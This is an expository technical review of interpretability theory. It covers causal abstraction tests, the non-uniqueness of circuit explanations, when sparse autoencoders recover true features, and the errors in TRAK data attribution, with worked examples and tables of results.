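Causal abstraction formally defines what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. Changing a variable in the algorithm must have the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding part of the network.

Suppose the algorithm adds two-digit numbers and has a "carry" variable, which is 1 if the last digits sum to more than 9 and 0 otherwise. For 27 + 64, the carry is 1 and the answer is 91. If we replace the carry with the 0 from 18 + 11, the algorithm outputs 81. To test a network, we run it on both sums, copy the activations that we think represent the carry from the second run into the first, and check whether the output is 81. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

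A network may spread a variable over many neurons, so researchers use an alignment map, a reversible function $\phi$ that turns the activations into new coordinates. They swap some of the coordinates and convert the result back with $\phi^{-1}$. Distributed alignment search trains $\phi$ to maximize the accuracy, usually allowing only rotations.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the test is empty if $\phi$ can be any reversible function. Any algorithm for a task then matches any network that solves it, under these conditions:

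- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- Every layer has some activations that lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, for the algorithm's steps.

In effect, $\phi$ can act as a lookup table. Each input has its own activations, so $\phi$ can map them to one coordinate for the algorithm's variable and another that identifies the input. After a swap, the combination of coordinates belongs to no real input. We can therefore define $\phi^{-1}$ to send that combination to activations that produce the algorithm's answer, in which case the match comes from $\phi$ rather than from the network.

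The experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that could not do the task. Language models had to complete sentences in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. With a flexible non-linear map, models with random weights reached 100 per cent accuracy on the swaps. This is the same kind of failure as a saliency map that stays the same under the randomisation test.

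Restricting $\phi$ to linear maps makes a match somewhat more informative. In the largest model, linear maps came close to a perfect match only after full training, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own. But this restriction assumes that networks store variables linearly, and there is evidence that they don't always. Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to decide how flexible $\phi$ should be. Testing on new kinds of input also helps, since the non-linear map failed on sentences with names it had not seen in training.

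#### Linear maps can also mislead

Several of the same researchers later found that a linear map can create a false match by joining two unrelated directions. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, give an example about grammar, which we can reduce to two activations. Let $a$ be −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and suppose nothing later in the network uses it. Let $b$ decide the verb, with "is" for negative values and "are" for positive ones. Both subjects are singular, so $b = -1$. Now use the coordinates $u = a + b$ and $w = a$:

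| Sentence | $a$ | $b$ | $u$ | $w$ | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The man …" | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | is |
| "The woman …" | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | is |
| "The man …" with $u$ from "The woman …" | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | are |

The swap makes it look as if the subject's gender controls the verb's number. A theorem in *Parasite Features* guarantees that such a linear map exists whenever one direction separates the inputs clearly enough and another steers the output. A second theorem covers rotations under stricter conditions.

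The problem also affects a hypothesis that researchers had taken seriously. Rotations had failed to find the carry variable in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model that is good at addition. A rotation followed by a linear map on two coordinates appeared to find it. But removing those two dimensions lowered the model's accuracy on sums only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. This is strong evidence that the model hardly needed them, though not proof, because other parts of the model may have compensated. The theory gives users a practical check, which is to remove the supposed variable and see whether the model can still do the task.

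### How many explanations fit one network?

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that the researchers could list every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

They first looked for circuits, subsets of the neurons and connections that reproduce the output without the rest of the network, and found 85 perfect ones. On average, they could interpret the neurons of each circuit as logic gates in about 536 consistent ways, which gives more than 45,000 explanations. They then started from algorithms for XOR and searched for matching parts of the network. They tried only two algorithms, but both matched perfectly, with 159 different placements in total.

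When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number but didn't solve the problem.

XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from the noise added in training, so it provides little evidence for ruling out explanations. Recent work suggests that the problem remains in larger models. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that circuits with little overlap can be faithful to the same task, because many different sets of connections add up to nearly the same output. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested groups of neurons in pretrained language models and found that alternative groups were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

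*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses a tiny network to show that some of this ambiguity comes from testing too few interventions. Two neurons, $A$ and $B$, both copy the input $X$, and the output is 1 if either neuron is 1. The circuit with only $A$ reproduces every output, and so does the circuit with only $B$. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help, because the two are equally small. But if we set $B$ to 1 when $X$ is 0, the network outputs 1, while the circuit with only $A$ still outputs 0. Only the circuit with both neurons passes all such tests.

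Whether ambiguity matters depends on the use. Méloux and colleagues accept that any explanation could be good enough if it predicts the network's behaviour and helps people control it. This may satisfy an engineer who wants to change one behaviour, but it is less satisfactory for someone who wants to know what the network will do with unfamiliar inputs, because two algorithms that agree on the tested inputs can disagree on others. The axioms for attributions also allow several answers, but people can often choose between them by stating their question more precisely. Méloux and colleagues still found conflicting explanations after fixing the question.

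Different circuits can also reflect real differences between networks. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) tested every set of hidden units in 30 recurrent networks that had learned the same task perfectly. The smallest set that carried the relevant variable had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. A circuit found in one network is therefore weak evidence about another, even if the two always give the same answers.

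Users can at least check whether a circuit depends on arbitrary choices. *Certified Circuits* (2026) develops guarantees that a circuit won't change when researchers add or remove a few of the examples used to find it. Like the stability certificates for saliency maps, such a guarantee makes an explanation more repeatable but doesn't show that it is correct.

### When do sparse autoencoders find the true features?

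A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites a network's activations $x$ as a sum of a few learned directions:

$$x \approx b + \sum_j z_j d_j, \qquad \text{with most } z_j = 0.$$

The directions $d_j$ form a dictionary, which usually has many more entries than $x$ has dimensions. The hope is that each direction corresponds to a feature of the network's own, such as "legal terminology". ("Feature" here means a direction inside the network, not part of the input.)

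Theorists have proved that SAEs can recover the true features under certain conditions. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) requires a large enough dictionary, activations so sparse that practically only one feature is active at a time, and feature directions that are all at least 90 degrees apart. The last condition is very restrictive, because a $d$-dimensional space has room for at most $2d$ such directions, and researchers use SAEs because they suspect that networks have many more features. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) allows more features than dimensions, but each data point must contain only a few of them, and there must be at least as many data points as features.

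#### Good reconstruction is not enough

Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove that an SAE can reconstruct activations perfectly without finding any true feature. For example, let the true features be (1, 0) and (0, 1), and let the SAE learn (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1) instead. It can still write

$$(1, 0) = \tfrac12(1, 1) + \tfrac12(1, -1), \qquad (0, 1) = \tfrac12(1, 1) + \tfrac12(-1, 1).$$

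The error is zero, but none of the learned directions is a true feature. In this example, allowing only one active direction at a time would rule out the wrong solution. Real SAEs allow dozens, which makes many more wrong solutions of this kind possible.

The theory also explains some known faults, such as dead latents, which are dictionary entries that never become active. Suppose one entry responds equally to both true features and outputs their average, (½, ½), while a second entry is dead. Adjusting only the encoder, which sets the $z_j$, or only the dictionary cannot reduce the error. Tang and colleagues prove that points like this are common. Training adjusts both parts at once, so they don't prove that it always gets stuck there. Restarting dead entries lowered the final error on Llama 3.1 8B, as the theory implies, although researchers were already using this method.

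A newer remedy, feature anchoring, requires researchers to know some features beforehand and ties some entries to the directions of those features. On artificial data, it raised a standard SAE's recovery of the other true features only slightly, from 84.9 to 87.6 per cent.

#### Do trained SAEs meet the conditions?

Nobody knows the true features of a large language model, so researchers test recovery on artificial data. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) placed 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, four types of SAE each explained about 71 per cent of the variance. Three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, mainly the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43 per cent. Tang and colleagues used data with only 1,000 features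 in 768 dimensions, which probably explains much of their higher recovery rate.

Korznikov and colleagues also ran a counterpart to the randomisation test on the language model Gemma-2-2B. They forced each SAE dictionary direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. These SAEs did nearly as well as ordinary ones on standard tests. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 on how well a language model could describe when a feature was active, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing facts.

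The comparison is less damaging than it sounds, because training can shape a direction considerably even if it stays close to its random start. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its start can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction at right angles to that start. With completely fixed random directions, the editing score fell to about 0.6. These SAEs still matched ordinary ones at detecting single concepts such as sentiment, perhaps because a dictionary with tens of thousands of entries will contain some good matches by chance.

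Another approach is to check whether two SAEs trained on the same data agree. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) shows that they can disagree even if they share a dictionary. For example, with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the activation (2, 1) can be written as either 2(1, 0) + (0, 1) or (1, 0) + (1, 1), both of which have two active features.

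They also prove that two SAEs will nearly agree if both have a low error on practically every input, features appear in sufficiently varied combinations, and directions that are active together are nearly at right angles. More precisely, for the combinations that occur in the data,

$$(1-\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2 \le \lVert Dz\rVert^2 \le (1+\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2,$$

where $D$ is the dictionary and $\delta$ is small. On artificial data, an SAE built to meet these conditions produced almost identical results in every run. On the language model Pythia-160M, it did not:

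| SAE | Reconstruction error | Similarity of dictionaries | Overlap of active features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.166 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| Also allows negative $z_j$ | 0.177 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| Adds a penalty to keep directions apart | 0.179 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| Adds a more powerful encoder | 0.148 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

An overlap of 0.40 means that two standard SAEs share about 23 of their 40 active features. According to the theory, the last two changes should have increased the overlap, but they reduced it. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training fails to find the best solution. The results don't contradict the theorem, which assumes errors much closer to zero, but they show that it is a poor guide to what happens in this model. Even if two SAEs agreed, their features might not be real, because both can make the same mistake.

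The practical lesson is to train several SAEs and trust only the features that recur, after comparing them with random baselines. As with saliency methods, theory has been better at exposing faults than at certifying individual explanations.

### What does TRAK preserve?

Data attribution scores training examples instead of input features. It has an advantage over most saliency methods because its usual question has a precise answer: how would the prediction change if we removed one training example and trained again? If $\hat\beta$ are the trained parameters and $\hat\beta_{/i}$ are the parameters without example $i$, the influence of that example on the prediction for $x$ is

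$$I_i = f(x; \hat\beta_{/i}) - f(x; \hat\beta).$$

Retraining a large model once for every example would take far too long. TRAK, a popular method, instead replaces the model with a linear approximation around the trained parameters, compresses the gradients from $d$ numbers to $k$ by random projection, and uses a formula to estimate the effect of removing an example.

Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, work out the error from each step. They compare a training example identical to the test example with one unrelated to it. With $n$ training examples and a true parameter vector of length $B$, the influence is about $B^2/n$ for the identical example and at most $B/n$ for the unrelated one, ignoring constants and slowly growing factors.

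TRAK's linear approximation causes an error as large as the influence itself, while the formula that replaces retraining adds hardly any. The scores are therefore inaccurate estimates and can rank examples in the wrong order, but they still separate large influences from small ones.

Projection is riskier because it shrinks large influences more than small ones. It multiplies the large ones by about $k/d$ and the small ones by about $\sqrt{k/d}$, so the ratio between them becomes

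$$B\sqrt{k/d}.$$

To keep the two groups apart, $k$ must be much larger than $d/B^2$. For example, if $B = 20$ and $d = 10{,}000$, the ratio is 20 without projection, 10 with $k = 2{,}500$ and only 1 with $k = 25$.

Tong and colleagues tested this in a simulation with 200 parameters. They divided the 5th percentile of the values for identical examples by the 95th percentile of the values for unrelated ones. A result above 1 means the two groups are well separated.

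| Influence | Ratio |
|---|---|
| True | 1.66 |
| After the linear approximation | 1.49 |
| After replacing retraining with the formula | 1.49 |
| Projected to 150 dimensions | 1.42 |
| Projected to 100 dimensions | 1.11 |
| Projected to 50 dimensions | 0.89 |
| Projected to 20 dimensions | 0.42 |

The theory explains why TRAK can work well despite large errors. It implies that users should look for groups of influential examples, ignore small differences in rank, and avoid compressing too much, although they can't apply the rule for $k$ exactly because they don't know $B$ or the constants. *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives separate guidance on choosing $k$ for a particular model and dataset.

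The main theorems require fewer parameters than training examples, so they don't yet cover the overparameterised networks that people often want to explain. They also assume that the loss function curves clearly upwards around the trained parameters. Experiments on CIFAR-10 photographs gave broadly similar results.

Even the exact question is harder to answer for neural networks than the formula suggests, because training twice on the same data can give different predictions. The starting weights and the order of the examples are random, so researchers average several training runs to get a reference value, as *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) notes. Influence functions, the older approach on which TRAK builds, can also track a meaningful response to the data that differs from the effect of retraining, according to work by Bae and colleagues cited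 in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026). Researchers can detect such a mismatch because they have a stated target and can retrain the model to measure it, at least for a small number of examples.
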